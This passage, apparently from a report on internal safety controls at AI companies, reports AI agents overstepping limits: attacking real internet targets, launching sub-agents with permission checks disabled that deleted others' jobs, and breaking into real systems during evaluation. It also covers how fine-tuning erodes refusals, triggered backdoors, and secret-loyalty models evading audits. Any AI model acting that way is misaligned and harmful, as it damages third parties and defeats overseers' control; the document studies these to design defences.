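Some contractors are paid to attack the model and can't work with the classifiers on, which justifies exempting those red-teamers by name but not everyone who shares a platform with them. In Anthropic's look-back, everyone outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams produced only 62 high-risk transcripts in eleven months, which suggests that the narrower exemption would have disrupted little work. The real blocking classifiers might have interrupted more conversations than that, since they also stop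 some harmless ones.

When a model acts as an agent, the audience has to include anyone whose systems it can reach. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. The rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs. The testers were few and presumably well vetted, but the people affected had no part in the test.

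The rule also only holds staff to the standard that customers face, and at Meta plenty of similar bots by ordinary users got through under that standard. If the reviewers accept a parody label as sufficient, sending them the employee's bots won't keep those bots from the public.

### Exemptions should expire

Every exemption should have an end date, and the safeguard should turn back on automatically that day. A reminder isn't enough, because its recipient may have changed jobs. The settings tool can enforce this by rejecting any new exemption flag without an end date.

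An expiry date would have limited the damage at Anthropic but not prevented it. If the flag had lapsed after 90 days, the classifiers would have started running on the feedback platforms in August 2025, or somebody would have had to request an extension and explain why 50,000 contractors needed it. Assuming steady use, about 36 million unprotected exchanges would have taken place by then. A shorter period would help more but would require more renewals.

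In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions, which apparently nobody had revisited, led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. An end date on those instructions would have forced somebody to review them.

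A safeguard that returns without warning could ruin a long evaluation, and engineers will object to this. Two weeks' notice prevents most of the problem. Having a classifier come back on unexpectedly is also better than having it stay off, because a blocked user will complain within the hour, while nobody will complain about a classifier that is off.

A more serious worry is that people will renew everything without looking. A forced re-examination can still find many problems. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and re-examined them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings, and required each of these to pass a new certification after repair. But it also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which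 left flawed environments in use for longer.

Renewal forms should ask for facts that may have changed, such as how many people now use the route and when somebody last tested it. An approver who reads "50,000 users, vetted by vendors" has to think harder than one who reads "extend internal flag, same as before". Some exemptions, including those for people who test dangerous capabilities, will need renewing for years, but renewing them by name each quarter is a small burden.

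### Turning off blocking should never turn off logging

A classifier scores a message, and it may also block the message, record the score for a reviewer, or both. Anthropic's flag disabled blocking and recording together. A better design gives scoring, blocking and recording separate switches, so that turning off blocking leaves the other two running. The exempt user then gets an answer, and the company gets a record that the classifier would have blocked the message.

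The feedback platforms would probably have been discovered much sooner under this rule. Sonnet 5's 1,197 high-risk transcripts average fewer than four a day over eleven months. Even if the blocking classifiers had flagged several times as many, a small team could have read them. The team would have learned that blocking was off from the first flagged contractor conversation in which the model had still answered.

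Two of Anthropic's incidents show how records help a company investigate afterwards. In the stolen key incident, the company could review the logs and form a view of what the contractors had done. In the deleted jobs incident, it believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it had no monitoring record.

Logging also creates problems. Red-teamers will set off the classifiers constantly, which could make the few flags that matter hard to find. The company can sort flags by purpose and read a random sample of those from red-teaming, but it shouldn't skip them altogether, for the reason the look-back showed. The logs will also collect dangerous answers in one place, so the company has to restrict who can open them. And logs are useful only if somebody reads them, which is a matter for the general monitoring of staff use. These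 problems don't justify keeping no record, since the dangerous answers exist either way.

### Sending a harmless request down every route

The inventory records which safeguards should run, but someone has to check that they do. Seeing the model refuse a harmful request doesn't show that the classifier is running, because the model can refuse without it, as in the earlier case of the new test page.

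The test therefore needs a request that the model will answer and the classifier will block. The easiest way for the company to get one is to make up a string of nonsense words that no real user would type, then train or configure its classifier to block any message that contains it. Antivirus companies do much the same with a harmless file that they have agreed to have their products treat as a virus.

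The tester first sends the phrase through a route where the classifier is known to work. If the phrase gets through, the test is faulty. The tester then tries every other route in the inventory, logged in as an ordinary user of that route, because an engineer's account may have exemptions or lack the ones that contractors have. Some classifiers check only what the user writes and others only what the model writes, so each route needs a second attempt, in which the tester gives the model the phrase in two halves and asks it to join them. The full phrase then appears only in the answer. Finally, the tester checks whether a flag appeared in the log.

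| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, with a flag | The classifier and the log both work | Test again on schedule |
| Blocked, without a flag | Reviewers can't see attempts on this route | Repair the log |
| Answered, with a flag | Someone has turned off the blocking | Look for a current exemption in the inventory |
| Answered, without a flag | The classifier isn't connected, or one switch controls both jobs | Close the route to outsiders until someone fixes it |

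A test of Anthropic's feedback platforms should have given the last result on the first day. Their users averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a daily test would have limited the gap to roughly that many exchanges, and a monthly test to about 12 million. A script can run the test in seconds, so there is little reason to prefer a monthly schedule.

The invented phrase shows that a classifier is connected, but not how accurate it is, which needs separate tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one such test. When Anthropic retrained the classifier on one of its public models to block fewer innocent questions, it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research biology. A classifier can pass that kind of test and still not run on a given route. Real but harmless biology questions are less dependable as test requests after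 such an update, because the new classifier may let through questions that the old one blocked. Some exemptions belong to individual accounts, and a test from any other account won't find them, so the company also has to read the list of exempt accounts.

The same idea works for checking that a test environment is isolated. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cybersecurity safeguards for evaluation, broke into real computer systems. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment, and the models had been told they had none. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.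 Checking for an open connection wouldn't have helped with the UK institute's runs, where the staff had opened it on purpose.

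## Reviewing changes to system prompts and configuration

A change to a system prompt or a configuration flag can alter a product for everyone who uses it, whereas an exemption removes a safeguard from one route. In 2025, such changes went wrong three times at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a different control failed each time. The results were public because xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on the social network X.

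### February: an employee who didn't ask

About a week after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

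Babuschkin added that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". That may explain why someone wanted the line, but not why one person could deploy it to every user. He also said that Musk wasn't involved. Because the line protected Musk's reputation, outsiders had reason to wonder whether that was true, and they had no way to check.

He promised no new control. He said the system was "working as it should" because open prompts had let users catch the problem. That is true, and at most other companies users couldn't have read the prompts. But users can only find a bad line after it is live, and a subtler one might have stayed for months.

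### May: a review with a way round it

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. When people asked about baseball or video games, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists have widely disputed. The replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday, according to Newsday (2025), and xAI explained them late that day.

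In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had "circumvented" the company's existing review process for prompt changes. VentureBeat noted that xAI didn't name anyone, publish the altered text or explain how the change got past review.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and got the answer about South Africa. Chatbot answers usually vary, but Grok's kept repeating nearly the same points, so she concluded that someone had inserted the response and accidentally made it appear far too often. Her conclusion fits xAI's account of a deliberate edit but doesn't identify the editor. Some people suspected Musk, who has made similar claims about South Africa, but no evidence has tied him to the change. Grok's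 output attributed it to a "rogue employee", but that isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt.

xAI promised three things. It would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and it would set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. Only the added checks could prevent a repeat, and xAI didn't describe them.

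### July: instructions that nobody meant to use

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released an update to code that the Grok bot on X depended on. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him. xAI apologised that Friday night and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), explained that the update had revived old instructions that the company had stopped using but hadn't deleted. The instructions were live for 16 hours.

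xAI said it had run experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. In a thread of extremist posts, Grok therefore produced more of the same.

xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. News From The States puts the shutdown after 5 p.m. Central time (3 p.m. Pacific), so the bot kept running for at least three hours after the company knew. The monitoring team xAI had promised was supposed to speed up its response to such incidents.

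Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether xAI followed a different process for its 4 July release and whether its evaluations had shown any sign of antisemitism beforehand. In August the company's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to lawmakers that it conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, according to Jewish Insider. That suggests the July update was tested and the tests missed the problem. But Lim also wrote that the bug "deviated sharply" from xAI's processes, which could mean that the update skipped some of them.

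That earlier release is the main rival explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing favours xAI's account, since the worst posts came on 8 July, within a day of the later update. But the weekend edit may have made things worse, in which case testing either change alone could have missed their combined effect.

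The model itself may also have been at fault. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who pointed out that a small prompt change doesn't make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Lim answered that nobody had altered the model. Both can be true, because an unaltered model can still be too sensitive to small prompt changes. If Bicking is right, xAI needed better training as well as better change control.

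The company deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also told lawmakers that it had added pre-release tests.

### Do the published prompts match what runs?

xAI's first promise in May was that the public could review every prompt change. Within two months there was a serious gap. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks system prompts, searched the history of the published ones for the "politically correct" line that xAI had blamed. It had never been there. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, concluded that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

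Publishing system prompts sometimes let outsiders see what had changed. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt and published the edit, so Willison could link to the exact lines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison from that November, describes xAI as regularly releasing its prompts.

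The published prompts have since gone out of date. In September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, showed that the prompt repository had last changed on 18 November 2025, although three other repositories had been updated that September. In the meantime, an outside collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, had listed prompts for Grok 4.2, which it described as xAI's latest model. xAI is unlikely to have left the prompts it uses unchanged for those ten months.

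In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic was the only other company to publish its chat prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published none for their leading systems. Anthropic has published its prompts since August 2024 and logs changes to them. The published text covers the Claude apps but not the API, and Willison found that it left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

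Outsiders can partly check a published prompt by getting the model to repeat the one it received. If several people use different tricks and get the same text, it is probably genuine, and a mismatch with the published version exposes an omission. A match is weaker evidence that the published version is complete, because the company may send other users something different or add text that doesn't appear in the model's answer. For instance, Willison found that GPT-5 received the current date through a hidden prompt even when a developer had supplied their own prompt.

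Nobody outside xAI can confirm that the system prompts it publishes are the ones it runs. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That gives the regulator a copy, but someone would still have to compare it with the live system.

### How CrowdStrike released a setting to everyone at once

Configuration changes can bypass the checks applied to code, and the best-documented example comes from outside AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration file that made more than 8 million machines restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

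CrowdStrike updated its product in two ways. New code went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everybody. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection settings, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, went through an automated validator and then straight to customers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that this content "is not code", but it was still able to crash the machines.

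CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error back to February, when the company released code for a new kind of detection. The definition file listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no problems for months because every file used a wildcard for the 21st input, which allowed any value, so the software never checked it. The July file specified a value, so the software tried to read the missing input, read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

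The validator had approved the file because it checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and not against the program that would run it. CrowdStrike's staff trusted the validator partly because earlier files had caused no trouble.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had. It took about ten days for the number of machines online to return to roughly normal. The company now tests every new file in the program that will read it. It releases each file to a small group of computers first, then to larger and larger groups, and waits between groups to see whether anything breaks.

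The case is most useful as evidence for staged release. A crash is obvious, so CrowdStrike's own computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes if they had received the update first. The case doesn't show that code review is reliable, since the mismatch was in the code and got through months of testing. It also closely resembles xAI's July failure, because in both cases a fault did no harm until a later update activated it.

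### What CM-3 and CM-5 require

The standard rules for this kind of change are in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, from NIST, the American government's standards agency. Federal agencies must follow it, and many companies choose to. A minor release in August 2025 did not change the text of either control discussed here.

Under CM-3, the organisation decides which kinds of change need control, then reviews each proposal and approves or rejects it, explicitly considering security and privacy. It documents the decision, carries out the approved changes and keeps records of them. A group must oversee this process and meet regularly or when set conditions arise. NIST includes configuration settings, so a company can't exclude a flag because it isn't code.

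Under CM-5, the organisation defines who may change the system and enforces this with physical or technical barriers. Optional additions include automatic records of access and dual authorisation, which requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change.

A company can satisfy the first control on paper and still fail the second, as xAI apparently did in May. It had a review for prompt changes, but somebody could reach the live prompt without going through it. The February failure was more basic because, by Babuschkin's account, the employee didn't ask anyone.

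Both controls leave many decisions to the organisation. A company that omits system prompts from its list of controlled changes could comply with CM-3 without ever reviewing one. CM-3 requires reviewers to consider security and privacy but not usage policy, so an AI company has to add that requirement itself. Some of the most useful parts are optional. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, NIST includes software that blocks unapproved changes only in its set of controls for high-impact systems. An automatic response to an unauthorised change isn't in any of the standard sets.

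### A procedure for prompts and flags

The company starts by putting every prompt and flag in one versioned store, which keeps each past version with its author and date. The live product reads its instructions only from this store, so any instructions in application code have to move there too, including those that programmers meant to be temporary. The company deletes retired prompts and flags from the current version, but they remain in the history.

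Each prompt and flag has a named owner who is responsible for what it does. When the owner changes jobs, the company names a new one before closing the previous owner's account. Anyone who proposes a change writes down what problem it solves and what users should see afterwards. Two sentences are enough, but a description like "improve responses" is too vague for a tester to check.

The software then tests the fully assembled prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Testing only the edited file would repeat CrowdStrike's validation mistake. Besides the system prompt, the assembled prompt may include the date, the user's saved preferences, descriptions of tools, search results and earlier posts in a thread. Flags control which pieces are included. Ten on-off flags can produce 1,024 versions, too many to test in full, so the company tests the most common combinations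 and every flag that affects a safeguard.

In some tests, testers check a known rule, such as whether the chatbot still refuses to explain how to make a weapon. In others, they ask the same ordinary questions under the old and new versions and look for unexpected differences. These comparisons can catch problems no tester would have thought to test for, such as a chatbot discussing South Africa in answers about baseball. Each question needs several runs because the model's answers vary.

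Next, a second person approves the change or sends it back. The approver needs to see the test results and how the assembled text has changed, not only the edited line. To limit the workload, the company can accept typo fixes on automated tests alone, but it should still require a person to approve any edit that noticeably changes the answers or touches a listed topic, such as medicine, elections or the company's own executives.

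The company then releases the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and monitors its behavior through classifiers and user reports. Small trials can miss rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, the company needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Posts on a public network also reach people outside the trial group, so the company should test the new version there on a share of replies rather than a share of accounts.

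If the results cross a set limit, the software automatically restores the last approved version. A person should also be able to restore it with one click, without asking permission. Writing new text in a crisis is riskier and should follow the separate rules for emergency access.

Finally, the company keeps checking that the live version matches the approved one. For each block of instructions, the software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character does. Every few minutes, it compares the fingerprints of the blocks the model is receiving with those on the approved list. If it finds a mismatch, it sends an alert and reverses the change. The company has to remove retired blocks from the list, because otherwise old instructions would still pass the check.

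### What would have caught each Grok incident

The table assumes that xAI's accounts are accurate.

| Step | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single versioned store | Records the edit but doesn't stop it | Stops it, if there is no other route to the live prompt | Helps, if the old instructions have to be in the store |
| Named owner | Gives the employee somebody to ask | No help | Might have deleted the old text |
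| Written reason | Might prompt second thoughts | No help | No help, since the change was accidental |
| Tests on the assembled prompt | Only with questions about criticism of Musk or Trump | Would catch it, but the editor went round the review | Would catch it, if the tests include extremist threads |
| Approval | Catches it, unless the approver likes the line | No help | Only if the approver sees the assembled text |
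| Small release | Limits the audience | No help if the edit skips this step too | Limits the harm |
| Automatic reversal | Unlikely to notice | Likely to notice the repetition | Likely to notice the hate speech |
| Live check | Catches an unapproved line | Catches it | Only if it covers the assembled text |

Requiring approval would not have stopped the May edit, though it is the obvious remedy for what happened in February. The live check would have caught the May edit however the person made it, as long as they couldn't also change the approved list. If the check had run every five minutes, the line about South Africa could have been removed by 3:20 a.m.

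The July incident is the hardest of the three to catch in review. The change apparently looked like a routine code update, so an approver could have read all of it without seeing the instructions it would reactivate. A test on the assembled prompt would have had the best chance of catching the problem, but only if the tester placed Grok in a thread of extremist posts and checked its replies, since an ordinary question would have given it nothing unpleasant to imitate.

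A small release would have helped even if the tests had missed the problem. If only 1% of replies had used the update, 16 hours would have produced about as many bad posts as ten minutes at full scale. An alarm on hate speech should have fired long before the 16 hours were up.

None of these steps would stop a bad instruction that the people in charge want. xAI's weekend edit in early July was in the published prompt, and nobody at the company has called it unauthorised. If an executive had approved the February line, it could have passed every check except a test on the exact subject the line covered.

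### One edit from start to finish

The headache sentence from earlier can show how the steps fit together. The engineer writes "Answer medical questions directly" for an app with 10 million users. All the figures here are invented.

The engineer enters the sentence in the store and explains that too many people with minor symptoms get a referral instead of an answer. The prompt's owner agrees that the problem is worth fixing. The software assembles the full prompt and runs 300 medical questions through the old and new versions, five times each. In 100 of the questions the user describes a possible emergency, such as a sudden, severe headache with a stiff neck.

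On minor complaints, needless referrals fall from 70% to 15%, as the engineer hoped. But the number of emergency answers that include advice to seek urgent help also falls, from 490 out of 500 to 405. The software rejects the edit because this is a drop of 17 percentage points and the company's limit is two.

The engineer tries again: "Answer questions about minor symptoms directly. If the symptoms could be an emergency, tell the user to get urgent help." Now 488 of the 500 answers about emergencies include the advice, and the number of needless referrals stays low. The edit goes to an approver on the policy team, who knows the usage policy's condition on medical advice and therefore asks a doctor to read a sample of the answers. The doctor corrects two of the test questions, the software runs them again, and the approver signs off.

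The new version goes to 1% of users, or 100,000 people. After six hours, 125 of their conversations have involved a possible emergency, and 13 of the answers lacked the advice, compared with about three expected from the tests. The software restores the old prompt and alerts the owner.

Eleven of the 13 come from voice mode, where a flag limits answers to two sentences. The model was using both sentences to answer the question, which left no room for the warning. All the tests had run with that flag off. The engineer rewords the text so that the urgent advice comes first, and adds voice mode to the tests. The new wording passes, and the approver signs off again because the text has changed. This time the release goes from 1% to 10% and then to everyone over three days, while the live check confirms at each stage that users are getting the approved text.

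The edit has taken about a week instead of a minute. At the rate seen in the trial, the whole app would have around 50,000 possible emergencies a day. If the engineer had released the first sentence to everyone, about 8,500 more people a day would have got an answer that didn't tell them to seek help.

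## Controlling staff fine-tunes and models without safeguards

Fine-tunes are harder to review than system prompts because a reviewer can't read them to learn how the model will behave. Suppose an engineer trains a company's model on 5,000 cheerful customer-support conversations to make it sound friendlier. Comparing the new model file with the original shows which of its billions of numbers changed, but not how the model will now respond to a customer who asks for help with fraud. The reviewer can read the training conversations, but they are a poor guide, because training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. The reviewer has to run the model, and will learn only how it responds to the prompts they test.

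Colleagues also use a useful fine-tune as a starting point for their own, whereas a prompt usually stays in one product. If somebody turns the friendly model into an appointment bot for a clinic, whatever the first engineer broke may still be broken in the bot, and the person who built it may not know about the earlier fine-tune.

### Versions that nobody tracks

In a footnote to their report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues write that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The resulting versions can be hard to track. They might contain harmful code by accident, and other employees might reuse them without checking.

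This evidence is thin because the footnote names no company and its only source is a blog post by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler (2025), in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, used public materials to argue that outsiders should assume a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise. The practice is still plausible, since making fine-tunes is an ordinary part of AI research. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported that OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning for customers. Its researchers will presumably still make fine-tunes.

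An engineer who inherits a faulty model can't count on further training to repair it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that had learned harmful behaviour and was then trained further on harmless examples. In one case, its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55. The retrained model no longer invented a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, but it described the picture using judgmental stereotypes.

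### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 judged each answer, and the researchers counted those with the worst possible score. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers to 5.5% of the requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% after training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, another harmless collection, had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

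Those models are old, but newer ones can also be fragile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 that had resisted every attack. After each was fine-tuned on only 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against one version and 85.7% against the other. The other skills measured declined much less, so an engineer who checked only whether the fine-tune still did its job could miss the damage. *SPQR* (2025) describes the same pattern in image generators, where picture quality often held steady or improved while harmful output returned.

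Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on several harmless datasets in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data, then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, one was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. The training method may explain part of the difference from the Llama 3 figures, which come from retraining the whole model. This study trained only a small set of numbers added to each model and left the original frozen.

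Medical fine-tunes also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares them with the models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

Most of these experiments used small open models, so the percentages may not carry over to a leading company's current models. But the experiments give a company good reason to test every fine-tune, including routine ones, because it can't predict the result from the engineer's intentions or the subject of the data.

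### A loyalty that audits missed

A fine-tune can also behave well in every ordinary test but badly when given a particular signal. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of their harmful requests, not far above the original's 1.8%. When they added three particular words to each request, the figure rose to 63.3%. A company that tested only requests without those words would probably have approved the model.

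In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a harder kind of model to detect, one that covertly favours a particular person. One concern is that leaders could use such models to seize power, but an engineer acting alone could also plant a loyalty. The researchers made three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, loyal to a certain politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

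The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations where the user's views didn't qualify, and in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models from the outside, without looking at their internal workings. They tried five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
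- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of its private notes
- removing the chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, while others also knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. No auditor in either group detected the loyalty in any of the seven trained versions, which gave 3,150 answers in total.

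Telling the auditor the politician's name helped a little. The best result was 17%, from directly questioning the middle-sized model, and most combinations of technique and model still detected nothing. Petri, an automated auditing agent, couldn't reliably tell loyal models from clean ones until it was given both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the smallest clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, which made the comparison hard to interpret.

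These results are discouraging for audits that rely on questioning a finished model, but they have limits. The researchers collected only 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and knowledge. The loyalty was also less dependable in unfamiliar conversations, so some audits may have failed because they never triggered it. A company's own investigators can also examine a model's internal activity. This study didn't try that method, which has exposed simpler hidden triggers in other work.

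Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned. The samples should have contained about 12 and three poisoned conversations, respectively, so Haiku gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

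### The ByteDance intern

The best-known confirmed case of an insider interfering with training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern belonged to the advertising technology team. Rumours put the damage at $10 million, a figure that appeared in the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). ByteDance called reports of the losses exaggerated.

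The company then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), it alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because they were dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, and said that its official projects were unaffected. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage to its products while seeking a large sum for the damage to its research.

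By ByteDance's account, an intern was able to disrupt training over two months. The intern's grievance resembles those in CERT's sabotage cases. The account doesn't suggest that the intern planted a hidden behaviour in a model, so the case is evidence that staff can interfere with training, but not that secret loyalties are in use.

### A register of every derived model

A company can start with a register of every model its staff have made from another model. It asks teams and also searches its storage and running machines for model files. Small add-on files that modify a model when loaded need entries too. Here is part of a register for an invented company.

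| Model | Parent | Training data | Owner | Harmful answers, out of 330 | Approved users | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Public model | 5,000 support chats | Support team | 9 (parent: 6) | Support team | 30 June |
| Clinic | Friendly | 800 appointment calls | Health team | 53 (parent: 9) | Nobody | 31 May |
| Attacker | Helpful-only model | 2,000 red-team prompts | Testing team | 318 (parent: 321) | Six named testers | 30 April |

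Clinic has failed its test, even though it was trained only on appointment calls. Attacker gives harmful answers almost every time, which is what its testers need. If someone later finds a fault in Friendly, the company can immediately see that it needs to check Clinic too.

The parent column should include any model that wrote the training data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which one model passed traits to another through harmless-looking data, so a fine-tune can pick up a fault from a model it was not fine-tuned from.

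A register misses any model that nobody enters and no search finds, such as one stored on a researcher's laptop. Its main value therefore depends on requiring staff to register a model before they run it for other people.

### A signed record of parent and data

The training system should write each record, because an engineer typing it by hand could forget or falsify details. When a job starts, the system computes a fingerprint of the parent model, the data and the training code. When the job ends, it adds the fingerprint of the new model and signs the whole record with a secret key that the engineer can't use. Anyone can later check that the record is genuine and that the model file hasn't changed.

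In a case like ByteDance's, this would help an investigator see which jobs ran with altered code. It might not stop the tampering, and it wouldn't help if the saboteur could change the signing system.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because an engineer who starts an authorised job with bad data still gets one. The company should therefore keep the data itself, not just its fingerprint, and have a separate model screen all of it. Screening a sample isn't enough. If one conversation in 1,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a poisoned one.

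Screening training data can't catch everything either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken refusals can evade toxicity filters entirely. Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the worst kind of answer to 87.3% of requests by training it on ten examples that contained nothing toxic, and none of the filters they tried flagged them. Lamerton and Roger warn that a sophisticated attacker could hide a loyalty in data that looks clean.

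### Safety tests after each fine-tune

The company tests each new fine-tune against its parent model, using the same questions, system prompt and settings. The questions should cover every part of the usage policy, and the testers should look at each topic separately, because an average over all topics could hide a large change in a few. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safeguards most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

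Small differences may be due to chance. Friendly gave nine harmful answers and its parent six, which is no cause for alarm, but Clinic's 53 can't be chance. For a reliable estimate, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating the fine-tuning as well as the tests, though it acknowledges that this takes more computing and energy. Repeating both suits a company deciding whether a training method is safe, but testing the same file several times is more useful for approving one finished file.

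People also need to read some of the models' answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. They also found that the verdict on a fine-tune could change with the judge or question set. A company should choose both before it sees the results, so that a team in a hurry can't pick the combination that passes.

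If the fine-tune fails, the engineer can add examples of proper refusals to the training data and try again. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Researchers may make dozens of fine-tunes a week and throw most of them away, so fully testing each one would waste a lot of time. A short automatic test can run whenever a model enters the register, and the full test can be required before anyone outside the team can use the model.

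None of this will reliably find a loyalty that appears only under rare conditions. Testing every plausible beneficiary with every plausible trigger would take too many audits. With 100 beneficiaries and 50 triggers, there are 5,000 pairs, and running 20 audits on each would take 100,000 audits, plus another 100,000 on the parent model for comparison. The search would also fail if the real trigger weren't on the list. Auditors would do better to test a short list of likely beneficiaries, starting with the company's own leaders and products, and use the remaining effort to examine the training data and the model's internal activity.

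### Who can use a helpful-only model

Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to advanced internal models, based on need and possibly security clearance. For helpful-only models, the tiers could be based on the tasks each person needs to do.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
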